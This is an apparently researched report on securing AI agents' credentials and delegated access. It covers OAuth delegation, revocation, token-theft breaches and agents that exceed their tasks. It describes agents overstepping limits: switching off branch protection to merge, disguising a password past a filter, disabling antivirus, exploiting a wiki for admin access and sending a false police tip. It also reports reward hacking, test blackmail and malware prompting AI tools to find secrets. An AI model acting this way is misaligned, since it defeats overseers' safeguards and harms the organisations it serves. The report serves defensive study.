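The malware also tried to use AI tools already on the machines, including Claude and Gemini, to find interesting files. GitGuardian found that the tools produced the requested list on only 95 of the 366 systems where the malware targeted them. Some refused, and others had configuration problems or could search only their own working folder. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security vendor Wiz, found fewer than 100 different working secrets in about 20,000 files the attackers obtained with the tools' help. Ordinary code in the same packages stole far more. Agents have become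 much more capable since then, so this low yield is a poor guide to what a similar attempt would find today.

The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make their victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 such repositories and GitGuardian counted 10,767. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in them, including 11,168 that worked. One stolen token could therefore expose secrets that had never been on the infected machine.

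GitHub quickly removed the public repositories that held the first batch of stolen secrets, but most of the GitHub tokens in them still worked when Wiz tested them over the following days.

| Time of the test | GitHub tokens that still worked |
|---|---|
| Morning of 28 August, over 24 hours after the removal | Almost 90% |
| Evening of 29 August | Almost 80% |
| After GitHub revoked tokens in bulk, by the evening of 30 August | About 5% |

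Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations affected by the leak, and most said they hadn't heard about it before, so they didn't know they had anything to revoke. Over 40% of the leaked npm tokens still worked when Wiz published its analysis. Nx has since stopped using a stored token to publish its packages, and a person now has to approve each release with a second login factor.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

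OpenAI tells security teams that stopping an agent's execution and revoking its authority are separate operations. A company that catches an agent leaking a secret may stop the agent and wrongly consider the incident over, when a token that another service already holds may still be valid. Revoking the credential also doesn't stop work already underway.

| Response | What it ends | What may continue |
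|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | New tool calls from that session | Use of copied secrets, and jobs the agent started on other systems |
| Revoke one token | New requests with that token, once the service enforces the change | The agent's work with its other credentials |
| Delete a leaked file | New copying from that location | Use of existing copies |
| Issue a new key but leave the old one active | Nothing | Use of the old key |

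A credential broker, a service that issues temporary tokens, can stop issuing them. OpenAI warns that responders must still deal with the tokens it has already issued, which work until they expire or someone revokes them.

To revoke the right secrets, responders have to know which ones the agent read. A log of tool calls may record that the agent ran a build without recording which files the build opened. In that case it is safest to assume that every secret the agent could read has leaked. If the developer's account holds 30 keys, the company may have to replace all 30, even if the task needed only one.

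### When revoking a token could trigger damage

The npm worm that planted itself in coding agents' settings, which researchers call ChainDrop, further complicated the response. It began spreading on 4 August 2026. Two days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reported that it had affected over 1,300 package versions, with a combined two billion monthly downloads. The download figure measures the packages' popularity, not the number of infected machines. Unit 42 detected the worm running in ten environments, though a single vendor sees only part of the total.

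ChainDrop looked for the settings and login data of AI coding tools, as well as developers' keys and tokens. It could also take temporary credentials from the memory of build machines, including some designed to disappear when a job finished. The Singapore agency advised organisations to rebuild affected systems and replace any exposed credentials.

Responders normally revoke stolen tokens immediately. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, warned against doing this first, because the worm could install a monitor that ran a command chosen by the attacker when a stolen GitHub token stopped working. He recommended disconnecting the machine from the network, preserving the evidence and removing the malware before revoking any tokens. Unit 42 found the monitor's installer in its sample of the worm, but nothing in that sample ran the installer.

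Disconnecting first is sensible even if the monitor never ran, because it also stops the machine from sending out more data. Waiting to revoke tokens is riskier, because the attacker can use copies from elsewhere while the company cleans its machines. Marinho explains that a disconnected machine can't detect that a token has stopped working. A company could therefore revoke the tokens from a clean computer once every affected machine was offline, provided it removed the malware from each machine before reconnecting it. A company that doesn't yet know which machines are affected has to weigh the possible damage from the monitor against leaving the attacker with working tokens.

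## Connected cloud accounts and the problem of acting for someone

Employees often connect their cloud accounts to an agent deliberately, so it doesn't have to find a secret on a laptop to get in. When an employee clicks "Allow" on a consent screen, the agent receives an OAuth token that gives it limited access to the account. OAuth works best when the user is present and the application does something predictable. But an agent may use its token weeks later, for a purpose the employee never considered, and may pass some of the work to other agents.

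### From one click to months of access

Suppose Dana, a sales manager, wants an agent to remind customers whose contracts are about to expire. The agent needs to use Dana's email account, and the grant works like this:

1. The agent's application sends Dana's browser to the email provider's authorisation server, which handles logins and issues tokens. The request contains the application's identifier and a list of scopes, which are the operations it wants to perform, such as reading and sending email.
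2. Dana logs in. The consent screen shows the application's name and the scopes, and Dana clicks "Allow".
3. The authorisation server sends back a one-time code, which the application exchanges for an access token and usually a refresh token.
4. The application attaches the access token to each request it makes to the email service. The service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and includes the scope that the request needs.
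5. When the access token expires, often after an hour, the application sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and gets a new access token. Dana plays no part in this.

This is much safer than giving the application a password. The token covers only some of what Dana can do, and Dana can withdraw it without changing anything else. But if access tokens last an hour and the agent runs around the clock, that one click leads to 2,160 tokens in 90 days. Agarwal, of the security company Averlon, explains that the application keeps its users' tokens on its own servers. So the safety of Dana's mailbox depends partly on a supplier that Dana's employer may never have examined.

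### When the user has gone home

OAuth already suits the simplest arrangement, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. In that arrangement, an agent consults the company's own tools while the employee who made the request waits, and one company system handles all the logins. OAuth may fall short when the agent works unattended, crosses into other organisations' systems or serves several people at once.

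Consent is one difficulty. When someone clicks a button in an ordinary application, the click is a clear record of what they wanted. With an instruction such as "deal with the renewals", the agent has to decide what the instruction covers. If the agent discovers at 2 a.m. that it needs the finance system to work out a discount, Dana isn't there to approve the access. Dana could have granted it in advance, but then the agent would also have had access on nights when it didn't need it.

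South recommends a protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) for such cases. The agent's request goes to Dana's phone with a description of the proposed action, and the agent can do other work until Dana answers. In *AI Identity*, a review of standards for identifying agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) object that people can't answer requests as fast as agents send them. South's own paper supports the objection with an example in which an analyst tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget and sets off hundreds of requests within seconds. CIBA is therefore better suited to occasional risky actions than to routine supervision.

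Another difficulty is that the service Dana's agent contacts may have to contact another service. The agent might reach customer records through an MCP server, which then has to log in to the system that holds them, such as Salesforce. WorkOS (2026), a supplier of login software, explains that OAuth protects the agent's connection to the MCP server by having a separate authorisation server issue the agent a short-lived token valid only for that MCP server. South noted in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised the second login, from the MCP server to the system holding the records, and that developers often built their own.

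Some of those arrangements could recreate the problem at Tymshare. If an MCP server logs in to Salesforce with one powerful account on behalf of all its users, Salesforce checks that account's permissions and never receives Dana's token. A limit in Dana's token then protects the records only if the MCP server's code enforces it.

### What a scope leaves out

On the consent screen, Dana granted permission to send email. The scope doesn't limit the recipient, purpose or task, so the token also allows many emails that Dana never had in mind.

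| What Dana wants | What the same scope also permits | Missing limit |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to customers with expiring contracts | Emails to a competitor | Recipient |
| A note about the renewal date | A copy of the whole customer list | Content |
| About 40 emails | Thousands, up to the provider's sending limit | Quantity |
| Reminders this month | Reminders next year, if nobody withdraws the grant | Task |
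| Emails that Dana's instruction calls for | Emails that text planted in a customer's reply calls for | Source of the instruction |

A conventional reminder program's code would supply most of these limits, but an agent leaves them to the model.

Combining scopes can add permissions that nobody wanted. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a standard for trading one token for another, treats a request for several scopes at several services as a request for every combination. An agent that has to read customer records and write to a calendar might ask for "read" and "write" at both services. It would then have four permissions when it needs only two, and one of the extras would let it change customer records.

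Services could define narrower scopes, but they have to do so before they know Dana's task. Narrower scopes would also make consent screens longer, and a user who faces 60 checkboxes will probably tick them all. A partial improvement, listed in the November 2025 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), lets an agent start with few scopes and ask for others when it needs them. But "send email" remains as broad as before once Dana grants it.

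*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey published in November, likewise describes MCP's scopes as coarse and contrasts them with research systems that tie a permission to a single operation. It also warns that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. An agent that may read a document does not thereby have permission to send it to an outside service for processing, even if it holds a scope that makes sending possible.

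### The Salesloft Drift breach

The largest known theft through connections of this kind relied on stolen OAuth tokens, not on manipulating a model. The tokens were taken from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales, which many customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens its customers had granted.

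*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), Google's advisory on the breach, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys, which Google judged to be their main target. Because employees and customers had put keys to unrelated systems in Salesforce records, a connection meant for sales conversations could expose those keys too. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which had accepted the attackers' requests because they came with genuine tokens.

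The advisory gives no number of victims. The usual figure comes from its lead author, Austin Larsen, who told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". The number that lost data could be lower.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, which closed the route into Salesforce. But customers had also connected Drift to other services, and on 9 August the attackers had used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked those tokens. It then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

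OAuth also limited the damage from the email thefts. The attackers could reach only the Workspace accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, whereas a stolen administrator password might have opened every account at the affected companies.

### Two breaches in 2026

A smaller breach in 2026 began with a product built for agents, Context.ai's AI Office Suite. Context.ai had released the suite in June 2025 with a feature that let agents act in users' other applications. In its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai says it stopped an intrusion into its cloud environment in March 2026, informed one affected customer and shut the environment down. In April it learned that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a company that hosts web applications.

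Vercel wasn't a customer of Context.ai, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a company account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The attacker decrypted customers' environment variables that were not marked as sensitive, and Vercel told those customers to replace any credentials stored in the variables. Vercel also warned that the wider compromise of the AI tool might affect hundreds of users at many organisations.

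Vercel traces the incident to the compromise at Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. Both explanations are probably right, but the second is more useful to other companies because their administrators can restrict which applications employees may connect to company accounts, even though they can't secure every supplier's servers.

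In June 2026, a similar but larger attack hit Klue, which the trade publication Salesforce Ben describes as an AI platform for competitive intelligence. According to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, the attackers used a compromised service-account credential to steal customers' tokens for Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive, Slack and other services. They then tried to extort the affected organisations. Huntress, a security company that was among them, told The Hacker News (2026) that it had lost business contacts, price quotes and other sales data, but no passwords.

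In all three cases the attackers broke into one supplier and gained access to many companies. Any connected application carries this risk, because its tokens can be stolen. But an agent is more useful the more accounts it can reach, so its supplier is likely to hold more tokens for each user, with broader scopes.

### Two tokens for the same email

When an agent sends an email with a valid token, the service's records may not distinguish the agent from its user, depending on what the token contains. Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the agent gets some of the user's rights and is indistinguishable from the user when using them. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and openly acts as the user's representative.

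A simplified impersonation token for Dana's agent would contain only the user, in a field called `sub` (for "subject"), and the scope:

```
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "scope": "mail.send"
}
```

A delegation token also contains the agent, in a field called `act` (for "actor"):

```
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "renewals-agent" },
  "scope": "mail.send"
}
```

Both tokens let the agent send the same email. If the email service records whatever identities it receives, its log would contain one of these two entries:

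```
02:14  dana@example.com sent mail to buyer@example.net
02:14  renewals-agent, for dana@example.com, sent mail to buyer@example.net
```

Now suppose the email offered the buyer a discount that nobody had approved, and the company investigates.

| Investigator's question | Entry with the user only | Entry with user and agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose permission did the sender use? | Dana's | Dana's |
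| Did Dana or an agent send it? | Unknown | The agent, if its token was not stolen |
| Which of Dana's agents was it? | Unknown | `renewals-agent` |
| Did Dana ask for the discount? | Unknown | Unknown |
| What had the agent read beforehand? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did a thief use the token? | Unknown | Unknown |

An investigator who sees the first entry might start by accusing Dana, while one who sees the second would check the agent's own records, where the prompt and tool calls may explain the discount. Distinguishing the agent from Dana also lets the company set different rules for them in advance, such as letting Dana delete a mailbox but refusing the same request from the agent.

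Many real tokens fall between these examples because they identify the application that requested them. This helped after the Drift breach because customers' logs distinguished Drift from their employees, and Google could tell customers to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user". But the attackers' requests appeared under that same name, so Google published the network addresses and software labels the attackers had used to help customers tell those requests from Drift's own. An application identifier is also less specific than an agent's name. South considers the identifiers MCP applications receive when they register insufficient to identify an agent, since one application can run many agents.

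Delegation also requires each agent to have its own identity. To get a delegation token under the standard, an application submits one token that represents Dana and another that represents the agent. If it submits only Dana's, it can get at most an impersonation token. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. The rest run them on shared keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from people, so they have no agent identity to put in the `act` field.

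Agents that operate a browser avoid the question by clicking buttons in a session where Dana is already logged in. South says it is nearly impossible for the website to tell their actions from the user's.

### Chains of agents

Suppose Dana's agent passes each reminder to a translation agent at another company, which passes the result to an agent that sends mail. The token standard can record such a chain by placing one `act` field inside another, with the current agent on the outside and the earlier ones within:

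```
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "translation-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "renewals-agent" }
    }
  },
  "scope": "mail.send"
}
```

This token gives the email service a history of earlier actors, but it doesn't establish who authorised the last step. Dana approved the first agent's scopes and may not know that the mail agent exists. The authorisation server issued the final token because its policy allowed the exchange. Jones and colleagues specify that a service may base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and that earlier actors are listed for information only. An email service that follows the standard therefore can't use this history to refuse anything an outside translation agent has handled.

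That rule makes sense as long as the history is hard to check. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain from one exchange to the next. An investigator may therefore find a complete chain, a partial one or only the last agent, depending on which servers handled the tokens.

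Authority should also shrink at each handoff. The translation agent needs only the text of one reminder, with no access to Dana's mailbox, and the mail agent needs only permission to send one message. If the first agent passes on its own token, both get all the access Dana granted the first. Token exchange lets an agent request a narrower token for the next agent, but whether it does so depends on the agent's design and the server's policy.

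Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The cryptography prevents later agents from removing those restrictions, so a token's authority can't increase as it passes between agents. But the cryptography can't determine which restrictions to add. Zhou and Zhang note that in some systems a model makes that choice, and a model that misunderstands the task could pass on too much authority even when the cryptography works perfectly.

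### How revocation travels

When Dana withdraws the first agent's access, the other agents may keep theirs. Jones and colleagues explain that a token exchange is a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. A system may pass revocations along, but the standard does not generally require it.

Suppose every token lasts an hour, and each agent hands work on just before its own token expires.

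| Agent | Receives its token | Token expires |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals agent | 1:00 | 2:00 |
| Translation agent | 1:59 | 2:59 |
| Mail agent | 2:58 | 3:58 |

If Dana revokes the renewals agent's access at 2:00, the translation agent can still obtain a token for the mail agent at 2:58, and that token works until 3:58. An authorisation server could prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from, but a long task might then lose access before it finishes.

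Tokens that agents restrict on their own are even harder to revoke, because the issuer may not know they exist. South describes the problem as largely unsolved. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one service notify others that access has ended, which works if they all support it and act on the message. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent may use a credential, so that a mail agent permitted to send 40 messages can't send more, even if revocation is slow.

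Revoking too much access can also cause problems. If two managers use the same mail agent, Dana's withdrawal shouldn't stop it from working for the other manager. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a research system that treats each delegation as a separate link and lets an agent keep its access while at least one independent chain of approval remains. They also point out that work may already be waiting to run. The mail agent could send a queued message after Dana cancels the campaign unless something rechecks the approval just before sending.

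### Standards in late 2026

The parts of this system are at different stages. When a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, "adopts" a draft, it agrees to develop the draft further but has not approved the result.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Published IETF standard, at the level called Proposed Standard | Tokens for impersonation and delegation |
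| MCP authorisation | In force, with the latest release dated 28 July 2026 | The connection between an agent's application and an MCP server |
| OpenID Foundation paper | Published advice from October 2025, not a standard | Existing methods and open problems |
| IETF draft on agent authentication | Adopted by a working group, still a draft | How to combine existing standards for agents |
| Drafts on delegated actors and actor chains | Proposals by individuals | Consistent records of who acted for whom |

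MCP has changed fastest. Its original design had no authentication, according to South. A June 2025 update defined the role of MCP servers in OAuth and required applications to specify which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for another (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2025).

The July changelog for the Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecates a registration method that let any application sign up automatically. South had criticised that method for creating large numbers of anonymous applications with no accountable owner. Under its replacement, an application publishes a description of itself at a web address that the server can check. The format of that description is an IETF draft, and the project's official site lists a move to a newer version of the draft for the next release.

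The main IETF effort began with *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using existing standards for agents. Its authors were engineers from companies including Amazon's cloud division, Okta and OpenAI. The guide would give every agent exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials that the model cannot access. When an agent acts for a user, audit records would also include the user. The IETF's working group on identity for running software has adopted the draft, and in September 2026 the group's own version replaced Kasselman and colleagues' version.

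The drafts by individuals address gaps in the published standard. Prasad and colleagues propose several ways to record and verify a chain of agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, because the existing specifications don't define one.

Experts disagree about how far this approach can go. Kasselman and colleagues think engineers can meet most of the need by combining existing standards, and warn that separate inventions will produce incompatible systems. Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems for agents require new foundations, because verifying an agent's identity doesn't guarantee how it will behave. Kasselman and colleagues have the stronger case on recording which agent acted for which user, since the `act` field already does this and companies mostly lack the agent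 identities to fill it. But their draft doesn't explain how to translate a task such as "deal with the renewals" into specific permissions. An agent whose scope is "send email" could still send the customer list to a competitor, even with a verified name and a fresh token.

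## Agents that exceed their task with no attacker

An agent can cause harm by doing something its credential permits but its user did not want, even if nobody steals the credential or plants text for the agent to read. Zorz (2026), in *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker*, describes a case that the company Pluto Security found in an agent's conversation log. A developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project. The project's branch protection rules, which set conditions for merging, blocked the merge. The agent switched the protection off, merged the change and switched the protection back on.

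An agent could also merge a change that nobody approved for other reasons:

| Source of harm | How the merge happens |
|---|---|
| Error | The agent confuses two changes and merges the wrong one |
| Manipulation | An outsider's comment contains an instruction to merge, and the agent follows it |
| Overreach | The agent understands the request, meets a rule that blocks it, and uses the developer's permissions to remove the rule |

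An agent overreaches when it pursues an assigned goal using access that nobody meant it to use for that goal. A more accurate model would have prevented many of the accidental file losses, but it might overreach just as often, because the agent in Pluto's case did exactly what the developer asked. Keeping outsiders' text out of the prompt would not have helped in that case either. The agent evidently had permission to change the rules, so the rules worked only as long as whoever held that permission chose not to change them for this purpose.

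### The LinkedIn test

The best-known laboratory test of this behaviour comes from Irregular, an AI security company. Okta's *What an AI lab's test reveals about the enterprise AI challenge* (2026), a blog post from a seller of identity software, describes agents that were given the simple job of writing LinkedIn posts and went on to publish passwords, override antivirus protection and forge credentials. But Irregular's own report, *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026), describes three separate experiments in a simulated company, and in two of them the harmful behaviour began with a request from an attacker.

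The LinkedIn experiment used two agents. The Author turned technical documents into posts and could run code. The Reviewer checked each draft and submitted it for publication. A data loss prevention system scanned every submission for passwords and keys. The test document contained a web address, a username and an administrator's password.

A malicious user asked for a post that included all of these access details, falsely claimed that management had approved it, and warned that the company would lose money if any were missing. The idea of publishing a password therefore came from the user, but the user never asked the agents to get past the filter.

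Their standing instructions made it hard to stop. The Author could not ask the user questions, had to keep working until the post was published, and had to try a different way after any error. The Reviewer had to make sure the post contained every requested detail and accept the Author's work "without too much critique".

In most runs, the agents refused to publish the password. In others, the Author cited management's supposed approval and the Reviewer gave in. The filter then blocked the post, and the Reviewer usually stopped there. In the remaining runs, the agents tried to disguise the password, sometimes well enough for the filter to miss it.

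Irregular does not name the models or give the number of runs, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how often. Irregular's shorter summary says no adversarial prompting was involved, which is wrong for this experiment. An employee might also believe a false claim that management had approved a post, but most would presumably ask someone once the company's own filter had rejected it.

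The antivirus experiment used a different agent, which ran a backup server and took requests through the company's chat system. An attacker asked it to download a malicious file, and the antivirus software blocked the download. The agent was likely to give up then, but in one run it found an administrator's password in an unrelated script and used it to switch off the antivirus software. The server accepted the password because it was valid.

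### A restricted page on the company wiki

Only one of the three experiments had no attacker. A user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over, and said the answer was in a forthcoming report on the company's wiki. A Lead agent passed the job to an Analyst agent, which had an ordinary login to the wiki, a shell and internet access.

The wiki allowed only administrators to open the report. The Analyst said so and apologised. But the Lead agent had instructions not to take no for an answer and to have its helpers "creatively work around any obstacles", and it kept demanding further attempts in increasingly urgent language that it composed itself. The Analyst eventually exploited a weakness in the wiki's software, gave itself administrator access and returned the information.

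Irregular argues that the simulated company did everything right by conventional standards, and that its controls failed because they were designed for a different threat. This is only partly convincing, because an ordinary security review might have caught two of the weaknesses. The wiki's software had a secret key in its source code, and someone had left the administrator's password on the backup server in a file the agent could read. The experiments do support the narrower claim that agents may look for such weaknesses during routine work, which most employees would have no reason to do.

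The instructions to be creative and persistent may also explain much of the result. Irregular says developers commonly give agents such instructions because they help agents finish tasks. But it reports no runs without them, so readers can't tell how much difference they made.

Two cases from outside the laboratory suggest that artificial prompts do not fully explain this behavior. In February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server ran into a password check, found another way to get full control of the machine and used it without asking. Irregular's source is a Reddit post, so the details are uncertain. In the other case, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's.

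### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, which describes what Claude models did on real websites. The company sorts the cases into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
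- Claude worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and one of the databases to a state agency, whose fee Claude had not paid. In these cases, Claude had access mainly through a live internet connection, which Anthropic had deliberately provided in some tests so that it could grade Claude on real-world tasks.

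In the best-documented case, reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of those pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

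Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The police had not noticed the tip themselves. Anthropic informed them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 81 days after Claude sent the tip.

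Most of the cases came from a review of old transcripts, which Anthropic began in July and was still conducting in October. Rijo writes that the review first covered cybersecurity tests, then expanded to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic has not said how many cases it found or how many transcripts it checked, so the report includes no failure rate.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. That seems fair, but the outcome depended partly on luck, since a more believable tip might have reached a detective. In September, Anthropic judged the behaviour in its more serious incidents unlikely to occur in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The police tip was much milder, but it came from a task unrelated to cybersecurity.

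Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that a new monitoring tool works reliably. It says the tool blocked every case in the report. A company that uses an agent to book travel or deal with suppliers' websites would find it much harder to disconnect the agent while investigating.

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did far more damage, running their own code on 41 of its production servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, but staff let the security evaluation continue. The evaluation tested whether models could find and exploit vulnerabilities on their own, so the breach does not show how often agents fail in ordinary deployments.

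### Why an agent keeps going

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence". Fortune quotes the company as saying that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given.

Companies want agents to be somewhat persistent. If a download fails because a server is down, a useful agent tries another server. But a refusal looks much like an error to a model, which may also be why agents turn to the shell when a file tool refuses a request. The user probably wants the agent to solve a technical problem such as a missing file, but an "access denied" message usually reflects someone's decision about who may see something, which the user may have no right to overrule. The agent often has little more than the wording of the message to tell the two apart.

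Training can make agents more likely to exceed their task, because a grader that checks only the result rewards a workaround as much as honest work. According to Axios, OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded after doing so. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and received credit for completing the task.

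Written rules can reduce harmful behaviour by agents, but they don't reliably prevent it. Zorz cites an artificial test by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4, an older model, blackmailed a fictional executive in 96% of runs. Adding three rules to its instructions reduced this to 37%. Anthropic says it has not seen this behaviour in real deployments.

Pluto proposes giving every agent a plain-language statement of the company's values before it starts work. In an early example, a coding agent declined to loosen a rule on approving merges and referred the developer to the security team. But Pluto has published no statistics on how often this works, and its only evidence so far is agents' own explanations of why they declined.

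### What Pluto measured

Zorz reports that Pluto examined 74,037 findings from its monitoring of AI conversations in real workplaces in September and October 2026, all of which it had rated Medium risk or higher. Pluto classed 55% as tool misuse, meaning an agent used tools it legitimately had in ways that put data or systems at risk. Less than 1% involved prompt injection that hijacked an agent's goal.

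These are shares of the findings, not of all conversations, so they don't show how often agents misbehave. Tool misuse also includes more than overreach. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake puts data at risk without getting around any restriction. A share below 1% could still mean as many as 740 prompt injections, not counting any that Pluto missed, and a single injection could do more harm than hundreds of careless commands.

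Some of Pluto's other figures are less alarming than they sound. Among organisations with at least 1,000 agent sessions a month that reported a permission setting, 94% had at least one session in which the agent could run commands without asking for approval. A single such session is enough for an organisation to be counted, so the figure could be high even if these sessions were rare. If three in every 1,000 sessions ran this way, at random, about 95% of organisations with 1,000 sessions would have at least one.

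On 47% of the machines where Pluto raised a Critical alert, an agent had deleted a folder and everything in it. Programmers routinely do this to clear old build files, and Pluto has not confirmed these alerts as attacks.

In September, Pluto's automated system rated 10.2% of sessions that wrote code as Medium risk or higher, along with 10.6% of those that built automations or agents, compared with 3.2% of sessions that produced other things, such as documents or messages. Coding agents usually have a shell and broad permissions, which may explain the difference, but code may also contain more for an automated system to flag.

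Pluto monitors organisations' use of AI, so it benefits if companies worry about their own agents. Zorz doesn't say how many organisations were in the sample, and they may not be typical, since they had already chosen to have someone watch their agents. The data supports the claim that risky behaviour without an attacker is common among Pluto's alerts, but it isn't enough to estimate precisely how common such behaviour is in companies generally.

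### What a valid credential proves

The wiki experiment involved forged access, which better software would have blocked. In the cases below, each system accepted a request it was supposed to accept, so fixing the software would not have prevented them.

| Case | Why the system accepted the request | What nobody had approved |
|---|---|---|
| Branch protection | The agent had permission to change the rules | Switching them off to complete a blocked merge |
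| Backup server | The password was the administrator's | Disabling the antivirus software to store a file |
| Police website | Anyone may send a tip | Sending an invented one as an exercise |

A valid credential shows that access is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone approved the purpose. For example, the invoice agent may be able to access the payment system without anyone having approved its reason for doing so.

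The backup agent found an administrator's password in a file and treated it as another way to finish the job. Nothing in the file explained what the password was for, whereas an employee who is given such a password usually gets it from a colleague who explains its purpose.

The purpose can also be missing from the records. If the project's log lists only changes to settings, it will show an authorised account switching branch protection off and then on again, as it would for legitimate maintenance. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know what the developer had asked the agent to do.

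## What each enterprise control checks and what it misses

In Pluto's branch-protection case, the project log could record what the agent did but not what the developer had asked for. Other enterprise controls have different gaps. Oswal and Cadeddu review the main ones and conclude that each works for the kind of principal it was designed for. For example, a staff directory suits employees, and a service account suits a program with fixed behaviour. They want to add a layer above these systems rather than replace them.

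Their company's version of that layer is running in a few private pilots, but they report no measured results. They concede that simpler checks inside the agent's software are enough if the agent has only a few fixed actions, works in one trusted environment, and no outsider will ever need proof of what it did. Following one ordinary task through the existing controls is a good way to test their critique.

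### A reply to a customer

OpenAI's guide mentions an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Suppose Omar works in support at a company that sells accounting software, and a customer, Harlow, complains that its data exports keep failing. Omar asks the agent to read recent cases about failed exports, summarise them and draft a reply to Harlow. The agent reads Harlow's case and 11 others, finds the cause and writes a clear, accurate reply. To reassure Harlow, it mentions that a regional hospital group is having the same problem while combining its accounts with a competitor's.

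The merger isn't public. The hospital group mentioned it in confidence in its own case, and company policy forbids telling one customer about another's affairs. Omar hasn't read the other 11 cases and doesn't notice the problem. The draft answers Harlow's question, so Omar approves it and the agent sends it, without any attacker or software malfunction being involved.

### User access management

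Oswal and Cadeddu point out that in user access management, administrators adjust people's access when they join a company, change jobs or leave. Agents don't go through these stages, so companies often let them use an employee's account.

When the agent uses Omar's account, the case system checks whether Omar may read each of the 12 cases, and the email system checks whether Omar may write to Harlow. Support staff may do both. Neither system checks whether an email to one customer contains information from another customer's case, because the company expects its support staff to know not to include it.

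The control still sets an outer limit. If Omar can't open the payroll files, neither can an agent using Omar's account.

### Service accounts

A service account belongs to a program and can be limited to the permissions that the program's code requires. Oswal and Cadeddu consider service accounts a far better fit for agents than employee accounts, and their design builds on them. The platform checks facts about the running software that the software can't choose for itself, such as where it runs, and issues a credential that lasts for minutes. The credential proves which program is making a request, but doesn't determine what the program should be allowed to do when a model chooses its actions.

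If the support agent had its own account, its actions would be recorded under its own name, and an administrator could suspend it without locking Omar out. But it would still need permission to read cases and email customers, so the reply to Harlow would still go out. The agent might have more access than Omar, because an agent that serves the whole support department needs access to all of the department's cases.

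### Network rules and API gateways

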